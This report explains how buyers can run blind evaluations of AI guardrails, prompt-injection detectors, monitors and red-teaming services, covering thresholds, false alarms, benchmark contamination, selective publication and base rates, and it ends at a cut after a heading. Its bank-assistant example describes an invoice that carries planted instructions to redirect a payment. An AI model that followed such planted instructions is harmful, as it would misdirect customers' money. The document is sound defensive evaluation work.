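# How buyers can run blind evaluations of AI safety and security tools

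## What are these tools, and what is a blind evaluation?

AI safety and security tools are products and services that companies use to catch attacks on an AI system and harmful content, or to find the system's weaknesses before an attacker does. Guardrails, or filters, screen a system's inputs or outputs and block or flag content they classify as harmful. Prompt-injection detectors similarly screen the documents and data that an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools) reads. Monitors watch a system's activity and raise alerts for people to review. Red-teaming services attack a system and report its weaknesses.

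A blind evaluation is a test of AI safety and security tools in which the buyer withholds information that could bias the result. Vendors do not see the test cases, graders do not know which product they are grading, and the people choosing a product see the results before they learn the product names. Buyers need a test like this because, to them, a filter that misses attacks looks much like one that has not been attacked.

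Two kinds of attack come up throughout this report. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a prompt, or in content the system reads, to divert the system from its task. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where a third party plants the instructions in something the system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the user is then often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to the way language models predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In August 2026 the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranked prompt injection first among risks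 to language-model applications for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents remain relatively few.

### One message through an assistant

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant to pay an attached invoice from a plumber. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a guardrail toolkit, lists the points where a filter can act, and the customer's message goes through most of those points.

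An input filter checks a message before the model receives it. This is the usual place to look for jailbreaks. The filter can reject the message or, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes, alter it, for example by masking sensitive data.

The assistant then opens the invoice. The plumber, or perhaps someone with access to the plumber's email, wrote its text, and nobody at the bank has checked it. If the text contains an instruction to send the money to a different account, the model may follow it. A prompt-injection detector screens the text before it reaches the model.

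Next the model calls the bank's payment tool with an amount and an account number. A filter can check both before the payment goes out. It can also check the text the tool sends back, which is added to the model's prompt and may include words that a stranger wrote. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on such tool outputs. When a detector flags an output, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a human, so a false alarm can keep the customer's task from being completed. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's routine confirmation that a password had changed.

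Finally the model writes its reply, and an output filter checks it for leaked data or forbidden content before the customer sees it.

A monitor covers the whole sequence. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full inputs and outputs and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. Someone still has to act on the alert, whether by banning a user or fixing the weakness.

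A red-teaming service sits outside this path. Its people or software play the attacker and then deliver a report. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide for buyers, distinguishes meaningful adversarial testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. The guide's warning signs include stock collections of jailbreaks that a vendor presents as original work, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. If a vendor tests only what the bank's assistant writes, and never whether someone can misdirect a payment, it leaves the more expensive risk untested. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about a physical bank. Lockpicks help a tester probe the building, but they arouse suspicion if the tester is trying to talk their way past the staff. A bank that equips its testers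 for the wrong job may get a false sense of security.

Product labels are a poor guide to which of these points a product covers. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) identified 13 filtering products on the market in 2024. All 13 advertised protection against prompt injection, but according to their own documentation, at least two did not scan the model's output. Many filters are themselves AI models, trained or instructed to detect harmful text. NIST warns that attackers can target these filters too, and that the filters may fail on the same inputs as the model they are supposed to protect.

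### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

A typical filter or detector gives each case a score and flags the case if the score passes a threshold. Comparing the flags with what the cases really were gives four counts. Palit and Woods put 500 prompts, 379 of them attacks, to several products. Their published rates for one product, Lakera Guard, imply these numbers:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
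|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 190 (caught) | 189 (missed) | 379 |
| Harmless cases | 7 (false alarms) | 114 (correctly passed) | 121 |

The catch rate is the share of real attacks that the tool flags or stops: 190 out of 379, or 50%. Research papers also call it sensitivity, recall or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags: 7 out of 121, or just under 6%. (The figures are too old to say much about the product a buyer would get today.)

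Merging the two rates into a single accuracy score can mislead buyers. Here the tool was right on 304 of 500 prompts, or 61%. A tool that flagged every prompt would have scored 76%, because 76% of the prompts were attacks, yet no customer could have used it. In real traffic, the share of attacks (the base rate) is usually far lower. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on that share, because the first is calculated only from attacks and the second only from harmless prompts. Measuring both therefore requires harmless cases as well as attacks, and OWASP's *AI security testing* calls including the harmless cases "positive testing".

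Both rates change with the threshold, so neither is a fixed property of a product. Liu's results for PIGuard are an extreme example. Liu tested the detector on AgentDojo, a public simulation of an agent at work in settings such as banking and travel. At the default threshold, PIGuard caught roughly 74% of the tool outputs that contained an injection and flagged 20% of the harmless ones. When Liu adjusted the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, the catch rate fell to 2.1%, or about nine of 432 injected outputs. A vendor could truthfully quote either the 74% catch rate or the 1% false-alarm rate, so a catch rate is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

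### Four kinds of evidence

Buyers meet evidence about these products in several forms, which differ mainly in who controls the test.

| | Who picks the cases | Who sets the threshold | Who reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Proof of concept | Usually buyer and vendor together | Usually the vendor's engineers, adjusting as they go | Buyer, often with the vendor's help |
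| Public benchmark | Outside researchers, in the open | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it, which may be the vendor |
| Buyer's own benchmark | Buyer | Vendor or buyer, before the final test | Buyer |

In a demonstration, the vendor briefly runs the product on cases it has chosen. This can show that the product works and what its alerts look like. A proof of concept is a trial in the buyer's own environment, often over several weeks. It is good at exposing integration problems, but people use the term differently, and some trials are more rigorous than others. If the vendor's engineers watch each miss and correct it, the final score measures performance on cases they have already seen. A public benchmark is a published set of cases with agreed labels. It makes results comparable across products, but anyone building a product can also see the cases.

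The buyer's own benchmark is a set of cases that the buyer collects to resemble its traffic and threats. The buyer divides it into a development set, which vendors may see and use to configure their product, and a holdout, which the buyer keeps from vendors until the configuration is frozen and then uses for the final measurement.

Setting the threshold is the clearest example of why the data is split into a development set and a holdout. Liu's study used the same harmless outputs to set the threshold at 1% false alarms and to measure the detectors. Liu points out that this favours the detectors, since a company deploying one would have to pick its threshold in advance. A buyer can reproduce that constraint by having the threshold set on the development set and then counting false alarms on the holdout. If the false alarm rate is 1% on the development set but 3% on the holdout, 3% is the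 better estimate of what customers would experience.

A buyer can run such a benchmark without a live assistant. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an interface that checks messages, retrieved text or tool data against a set of filters without generating a reply. Where products offer a similar interface, the buyer can run the same cases through each one and count the flags. This tests the filter alone, so it doesn't show whether a missed attack would have done any damage. For that, OWASP advises sending attacks through the system as customers use it, with the same model version, tools, permissions and filters as in production, and repeating the runs because model behaviour varies. A buyer with a payment tool to protect will probably want both tests.

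### Three kinds of blinding

In a product test, blinding means withholding from vendors, graders or decision-makers the information that could bias what they do. Medicine uses the same precaution, because a radiologist who already knows the biopsy result is a poor judge of how much the scan alone reveals.

Vendors do not see the holdout cases, which removes the bias that comes from fitting a product to its test. Vendors can introduce this bias without being dishonest, since engineers naturally fix the failures they see, and a rule written for one known attack may not stop the next. Training data that contains test inputs can cause the same bias. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, the public benchmark on which that detector ranked first.

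In a blind evaluation, graders do not know which product gave an output. This removes expectation bias, the tendency to resolve a doubtful case in favour of the product one already believes in. Blinding matters most when grading requires judgement, such as deciding whether a monitor's alert gave a reviewer enough to act on or whether a red team's finding is serious. It matters less if a filter returns only "flag" or "pass" and the buyer fixed the correct answers beforehand, because a script can then do the counting. OWASP notes that obvious matching patterns cannot detect some harmful outputs, so a human or another AI model has to assess them. The buyer should remove the vendor's name and house style, as far as possible, before those graders see the output.

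The buying committee reads the test results for Products A, B and C, applies the criteria it wrote down earlier, and ranks the products before learning their names. This stops members from favouring a familiar brand or an existing supplier, and from changing the criteria afterwards until the product they expected to win does. The committee must eventually consider price and contract terms, which will often identify the vendor, so this blinding can cover the review of test results but not the whole purchase.

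These protections are separate, so a buyer who hides the cases perfectly can still have a committee that finds reasons to dismiss the winning tool. None of them fixes a bad set of cases. If the bank's holdout contains only typed jailbreaks, even a perfectly blind test won't show how the tools handle invoices.

### The decision the test serves

The test exists to settle whether to buy, which product, and at what setting.

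A paid product is worth buying only if it beats what the buyer would realistically use instead, such as the model's own refusals, a free detector or a general-purpose model instructed to classify messages. Palit and Woods tested GPT-3.5 Turbo as a baseline of the last kind, and it caught 94% of the attacks in their set but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. Sometimes it is better to buy nothing. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and argues that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. For the bank, a hard limit on what the payment tool can do may be more useful than another filter.

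The choice of product is hard to separate from the choice of setting. In the same test, Protect AI's LLM Guard caught 60% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 12%, while Lakera Guard caught 50% with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Those figures do not show which is the better detector, because one product may have had a more sensitive threshold. The buyer has to decide first how many false alarms it can accept, then compare catch rates at that level. The acceptable level may vary within a single assistant. For example, the bank could reasonably accept more false alarms on payments to new accounts than on questions about opening hours.

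## Why do demonstrations and public scores mislead buyers?

A vendor's demonstration and a published benchmark score can both be accurate and still overstate how well a product will work for the buyer. This is because someone has usually chosen the test cases, the threshold, the benchmark, the training data or the winner before the buyer sees a score, and each of those choices tends to raise the score, even if everyone is honest.

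### Choosing the cases and the threshold

Suppose a filter catches 60 of the 100 attacks that a vendor has on file. If the vendor builds a twenty-attack demonstration from those 60, the buyer sees a catch rate of 100%. A filter that catches only 30 of the 100 could give the same demonstration, so the perfect score doesn't help the buyer tell the two apart. Even a very poor filter catches enough attacks to fill a demonstration. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 935 harmful prompts, and the weakest, a community version of Meta's LlamaGuard, caught 4.5% of them, or about 42.

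Vendors can select harmless cases in the same way. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, built a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on test data resembling its training data. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct.) The same detector flagged roughly a third of a set of harmless prompts from public collections. The researchers had picked prompts on security-related topics to provoke false alarms, so this rate doesn't predict how often the detector would flag ordinary traffic. But a bank's customers do ask about passwords and fraud, and a vendor can easily leave those questions out of a demonstration.

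Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores has a similar effect. Suppose the demonstration includes 20 harmless messages, and the engineer sets the threshold just above the highest score among them. The demonstration will then have no false alarms, however poor the product is. But a 21st harmless message from the same source is as likely as any of the other 20 to have the highest score, so on average it has a 1 in 21 chance, or nearly 5%, of setting off a false alarm. At that rate, an assistant that handles 10,000 harmless messages a day would flag about 480 of them.

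That calculation assumes the demonstration resembles the buyer's traffic. If it doesn't, the threshold may be much further off. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on 18 public datasets and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two of the datasets to 0.73 on another. Even retraining the same detector can change the best threshold. When Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random seeds, the threshold that worked best on their tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. These were the researchers' own detectors rather than commercial products, but the results suggest that a threshold chosen on one set of cases may not suit another.

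### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

The most direct evidence on whether a public score predicts performance elsewhere comes from Liu, who compared fifteen detectors on three benchmarks: AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. The detectors included Meta's Prompt Guard models and several built for agents. Like AgentDojo, τ-bench simulates an agent at work. Its agent handles customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers, with and without planted instructions.

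Both agent benchmarks come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the tools' outputs, which were known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. In τ-bench, Liu put the attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. For each benchmark, Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless cases and measured how many attacks the detector caught.

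| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 36.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| TestSavant-L | 16.3% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| JasperLS | 4.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
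| Qualifire Sentinel | 4.6% | 61.1% | 21.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% |

*Catch rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, from Liu.*

PIGuard ranked first of fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. In 53 of the 105 possible pairs of detectors, the one that did better on BIPIA also did better on AgentDojo, which is about what chance would produce. Liu reports this as a Kendall's τ of 0.01, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed rankings. Agreement was somewhat higher between AgentDojo and τ-bench (0.28) and between BIPIA and τ-bench (0.31). With only fifteen detectors, none of these three values is statistically distinguishable from zero, but that doesn't show that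 the rankings are unrelated.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) reached a similar conclusion with detectors they built themselves. The best detector changed with the test setting, and a simple word-based model stayed competitive on a benchmark where more sophisticated models might have been expected to score higher.

False alarms were more predictable. Liu ran each detector at its default threshold on clean tool outputs, and the ranking by false-alarm rate on AgentDojo predicted the ranking on τ-bench fairly well (0.67). ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 67% on τ-bench, while Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% and none. Because one false alarm can stop a whole task, ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69% of the AgentDojo tasks. Performance on ordinary prose did not predict performance on either benchmark, and ProtectAI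 v2 flagged only about 1% of business emails.

The catch rates in the table are probably too high. All the attacks were static, and an attacker who adapts would lower the figures. Setting the thresholds on the test data also favoured the detectors. Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidier data than real tools return, and different detectors might have done better if the τ-bench attacks had been hidden somewhere other than product names. Liu didn't test any commercial detectors sold through an API, so the results don't show how those products would rank.

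### Publishing only the good results

Liu's table also shows how much a vendor could gain by choosing which benchmark result to publish. The average catch rate for the fifteen detectors across the three benchmarks is 34%. If each developer published only its detector's best result, the average published figure would be 58%, even though each result would be accurate.

Buyers often can't see how many tests a vendor ran. Shire and Kim note that the documentation for two widely available injection detectors relies on private test sets that outsiders can't check.

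The best-documented case of selective publication concerns chat models rather than safety tools. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

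Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. A company that withdrew the lower score would have moved up the leaderboard without improving its model.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference between the two scores is ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlap. It also says any provider may submit as many versions as capacity allows. The objection about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can keep the highest of several scores benefits from noise. Several of the people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

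The operators also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find out which version users prefer, according to The Decoder. Picking the best version this way is sensible product development, but advertising the score that got it selected is a problem, because a fresh test would give a fairer one. The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, has a policy updated in April 2026 that requires providers to confirm in writing that a pre-release model is identical to the one they intend to release.

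### Training on the benchmark

PIGuard did very well on BIPIA but very badly on AgentDojo, partly because its published training data includes the 1,116 BIPIA inputs mentioned earlier. Liu's audit suggests a subtler explanation than PIGuard having memorised the answers.

BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found exact copies only from the training half. Training on that half is standard practice. Liu's main results use only the test half, where PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks, compared with 97.9% across both halves. So PIGuard's score didn't depend on having seen the particular attacks. But it had trained on the same kinds of emails and tables, with similar attacks inserted in the same way.

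A second comparison tests whether PIGuard benefited from training on attack text without its surroundings. PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, another public collection, but as short standalone prompts. Liu had used all 62 to build the τ-bench attacks, placing them inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine. With only nine attacks outside the training data, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

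The likely reason is that a detector scores the whole input. A classifier trained on suspicious sentences in emails learns how those emails differ from clean ones, and some of what it learns may not apply to a database record containing the same sentence. Horizon-Labs's results are consistent with this explanation. Its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and it had the highest catch rate on both agent benchmarks, although Liu searched the five relevant sources and found no material from those benchmarks. The explanation rests on only two detectors because the other developers hadn't published enough data to audit. In addition, Liu's search could find only exact copies.

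Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, found the same pattern with a different method. Fomin's detectors read the internal activity of a language model, and Fomin scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. When the training and test cases came from the same 18 datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin instead tested on a dataset left out of training, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four underlying models.

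One plausible cause is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can then label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from, without recognising an attack. Fomin trained a classifier that identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. However, removing the most obvious shortcuts didn't close the gap, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused it.

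Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* shows how a comparison that buyers might read can mislead them. It took its attacks from BIPIA and its harmless prompts from a different collection, and concluded that PIGuard detected attacks well and let harmless prompts through. But the published figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. The comparison also didn't mention that PIGuard had been trained on BIPIA data.

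A vendor's statement that it used a "held-out test set" is weak evidence if the test set came from the same source as the training data. Sometimes the test items themselves are also in the training data. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that 899 of the 900 test items in one benchmark had ended up in the classifier's training data, so its developers dropped that benchmark. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a 27.1% overlap with one Russian set of injection attacks.

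Such overlaps seem to inflate some scores more than others. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* found that, for most of its other benchmarks, removing the overlapping items changed the F1 score by at most 0.017. *StepGuard* (2026) retrained its guardrail without examples whose tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks, and performance didn't systematically fall. A buyer who finds an overlap has good reason to ask for a new test, but can't tell from the overlap alone how far to discount the old score.

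### Is a drop on new prompts proof of contamination?

Young's study tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that contamination, meaning the presence of test items in training data, may be responsible, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

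Some of the apparent drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through gets all those harmless prompts right, so its accuracy will fall on the new set even if it catches attacks at exactly the same rate. Working back from Young's published rates gives a rough catch rate for each set:

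| Model | Accuracy: public | Accuracy: new | Catch rate: public | Catch rate: new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

(The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set, which Young doesn't report separately.)

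For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the change in the mix of prompts explains nearly all of a 26-point fall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singles out for generalising best, caught about half the attacks in both sets and flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. But Qwen3Guard's catch rate did collapse, and the change in mix can't explain that.

Contamination is still not the only possible explanation. The public attacks tend to be blunt requests or well-known jailbreaks, whereas many of the new ones present a harmful request as research or corporate business. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and notes that this could have biased them towards styles expected to succeed. Whether a filter should block some of them also depends on the buyer's policy. One of the published examples is a customer's emotional plea for a late refund, and another asks which household chemicals should never be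 mixed. Young's error rates count most prompts of these kinds as misses if the filter lets them through, but many companies would want it to allow them.

A researcher would need new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty to isolate the effect of contamination. Liu's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar attacks comes closer to this, and familiarity with the attack text made little difference in it. The cause may not matter much to a buyer, though. Qwen3Guard's public score was a poor guide to how it handled disguised requests, so a buyer who expects such requests needs to test for them.

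### Picking the winner of a noisy contest

Even if nobody has selected the cases or trained on them, the winner's score will usually be too high. Suppose eight products each catch 80% of attacks in the long run, and a buyer tests all of them on the same 50 attacks. Each product catches 40 on average, but results vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8 attacks. The highest of eight such results is, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner catches roughly 44 out of 50, or 88%.

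The lowest scorer would average about 72%, so the buyer would probably see a gap of around 16 points between the highest and lowest scores, even though all eight products are equally good. There is also about a one in three chance that at least one product would reach 90%. If the buyer then tested the top scorer on new attacks, it would catch 80% of them on average, and the buyer might wrongly conclude that the product had got worse.

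The calculation assumes the products make their mistakes independently. In practice, products tend to miss some of the same attacks, which narrows the gap. They also differ in quality, so the top scorer is usually better than average, but its score still tends to overstate how good it is.

This effect, known as the winner's curse, affects real leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that it inflated the top scores on 14 language model benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%, which the researchers adjusted to 78.3%. The difference matters because seven of the benchmark's 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation. The researchers couldn't reliably separate the top 13 models.

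Keeping the test secret doesn't remove the winner's curse, because it comes from chance rather than from anything the vendors do. It will probably affect a buyer's own blind evaluation more than SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, because few buyers will have that many attacks. Buyers can borrow the method Xu and colleagues used to check their correction. They ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, repeating this with 200 different splits per benchmark. The winner's original score was off by an average of 2.38 points.

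For the bank, this would mean choosing a product on one half of the holdout and reporting its catch rate on the other half. Each half contains fewer attacks than the full holdout, so the choice would be less reliable. The bank could instead choose on the full holdout, then test only the winner on a fresh batch of cases before signing.

### What a demonstration can show

Vendors have good reasons to demonstrate their products. A buyer needs to know whether a detector connects to its systems, accepts the file types its customers send and produces alerts that staff can understand, and a few well-chosen cases can show this. The buyer can also easily rule out a product that fails on its own vendor's examples.

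Vendors may also worry that an outsider will set the product up badly, and the evidence supports them. Sheltron accepts a label that identifies where a piece of text came from. It flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when Liu labelled them as "other", but only 4.4% when they had the correct label for tool results. In Young's study, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B varied between 48.6% and 69.3% depending on the prompt template. A buyer who excludes the vendor from set-up may end up measuring its own mistakes, so it makes sense to let the vendor's engineers configure the product on the development set.

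## What should the buyer measure?

A safety or security tool is worth paying for if it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. It also disrupts work by blocking some harmless requests, slowing the system down and giving staff alerts to read. A buyer needs to measure both effects, in units close to what the business gains or loses.

For the bank, harm means a payment sent to a thief or a customer's data leaked, so the bank should count how many of these the tool prevents. Disruption is the number of customers' tasks the tool stops, the delay it adds and the hours staff spend on alerts. Catch rates and false-alarm rates are useful because they are easy to measure and the buyer can work out most of these quantities from them. Accuracy is much less useful because it depends on the share of attacks in the test set.

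### An early comparison of products

Palit and Woods's comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters. They found 13 products, four open source and nine proprietary. Only four of the proprietary vendors offered a free trial. The published results cover all four open-source products and three proprietary ones.

The 500 test prompts covered four imaginary applications: a translator, a personal-finance chatbot, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. The researchers wrote some attacks by hand and generated the rest with attack software. They ran the test once with the user's prompt alone and once with the application's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in front of it.

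| | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | With system prompt: accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (baseline) | 84.8% | 93.9% | 43.8% | 78.4% | 98.9% | 85.9% |
| Rebuff | 71.4% | 84.0% | 68.0% | timed out | – | – |
| LLM Guard | 67.0% | 60.4% | 12.3% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Vigil | 61.5% | 51.6% | 9.0% | 54.8% | 41.6% | 4.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 60.8% | 50.1% | 5.7% | 74.6% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
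| Azure Prompt Shield | 50.2% | 36.4% | 6.6% | 58.8% | 48.0% | 7.4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 45.0% | 30.0% | 8.2% | 46.0% | 31.9% | 9.9% |
| LangKit similarity scanner | 38.4% | 21.8% | 9.9% | 55.0% | 45.3% | 14.8% |
| LangKit canary scanner | 34.2% | 13.0% | 0% | 34.8% | 13.9% | 0% |

*Results for 2024 versions, from Palit and Woods.*

The GPT-3.5 baseline had the highest accuracy, 84.8%, but it flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts. With the system prompt added, it flagged 85.9% of them and still had the highest accuracy. A tool that flagged every prompt would have been 75.8% accurate, more than any of the security products in either run.

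Including the system prompt also moved Lakera Guard from behind LLM Guard to ahead of it in the share of attacks caught. Lakera Guard's catch rate rose by about 21 percentage points, but its false-alarm rate more than doubled. LLM Guard's catch rate fell slightly, and its false-alarm rate tripled. It's therefore important to send each product exactly the text it would receive in production.

Palit and Woods also tried a public set of 662 prompts, about 60% of them harmless. Accuracy rose for every security product, and they concluded that the tools detected attacks better on this set. But some products caught a smaller share of attacks. The LangKit canary scanner's catch rate fell from 13.0% to 2.2%, while its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 61.0% because it flagged almost nothing and most of the prompts were harmless.

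The study also had only 121 harmless prompts, and Palit and Woods acknowledge that their attacks came from research rather than from records of real attackers. They report that the baseline missed every hand-written attack once the system prompt was added. That can't be right if the baseline caught 98.9% of all attacks, since about a fifth of them were hand-written.

### Why F1 misleads too

F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test set, although researchers often report it because accuracy is unreliable when a set is lopsided. On Palit and Woods's 500 prompts, a tool that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.86, higher than any of the security products. In *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their own company's detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) calculate that flagging everything in a collection of 16 public benchmarks gives an F1 of 84.44%.

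Using equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases lowers the score for flagging everything to 0.67, but it creates a different problem. Suppose a buyer tests two filters on 100 attacks and 100 harmless messages:

| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter A | 98 | 10 | 94.0% | 0.942 |
| Filter B | 90 | 1 | 94.5% | 0.942 |

The two filters' F1 scores are practically identical. But if the buyer's real traffic were a million messages, 100 of them attacks, Filter A would catch eight more attacks than Filter B and raise about 90,000 more false alarms, or roughly 11,000 for each extra attack caught. Few companies would accept that trade, and the F1 scores don't reflect it.

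The same thing happens when a vendor uses F1 to choose a threshold. Goehausen and Sousa's detector had its best F1, 98.7%, at a setting that flagged 4.2% of harmless cases. A vendor that maximised F1 would have shipped that setting. When they limited false alarms to 1%, F1 fell to 97.4% and the catch rate fell only from 98.9% to 95.4%.

F1 can also hide differences between detectors. Akinrele and Gowda compared two detectors whose macro-F1 scores (the average of F1 for attacks and F1 for harmless prompts) were both about 0.75 on one set of unfamiliar prompts. With false alarms held to 1%, one caught 34% of attacks and the other 46%. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends against using a single F-score because a false block creates some work for a reviewer, while a missed violation goes through unnoticed.

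### How many alerts are real?

Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million messages then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless messages. The filter catches 90 of the attacks and also flags 9,999 harmless messages, so 90 of its 10,089 alerts are real, or 0.9%. As a formula:

share of alerts that are real = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

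Researchers call this share precision, or positive predictive value. A reviewer would read about 111 false alerts for every real one. If the filter blocks messages automatically, it stops about 111 harmless messages for every attack.

The argument comes from intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in computer logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore all alarms if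 too few were real. Nobody had tested this with security staff, so the evidence was indirect. It came from settings such as power stations and paper mills, where most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Few buyers know their base rate, so it makes sense to try several. With a 90% catch rate, the share of alerts that are real would be:

| Base rate | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
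|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

A vendor's idea of a realistic base rate may be very different from the buyer's. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaving agents, reports that one monitor caught 95.4% of the bad runs and flagged 5.6% of the good ones. Assuming that 8.1% of runs are bad, the paper calculates that about 60% of the monitor's alerts would be real. If one run in 10,000 were bad, only about one alert in 590 would be real.

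Buyers should also be wary of the reverse figure, the share of passed messages that are harmless. In the example above it is 99.999%, but 99.99% of the messages were already harmless before filtering.

### Catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

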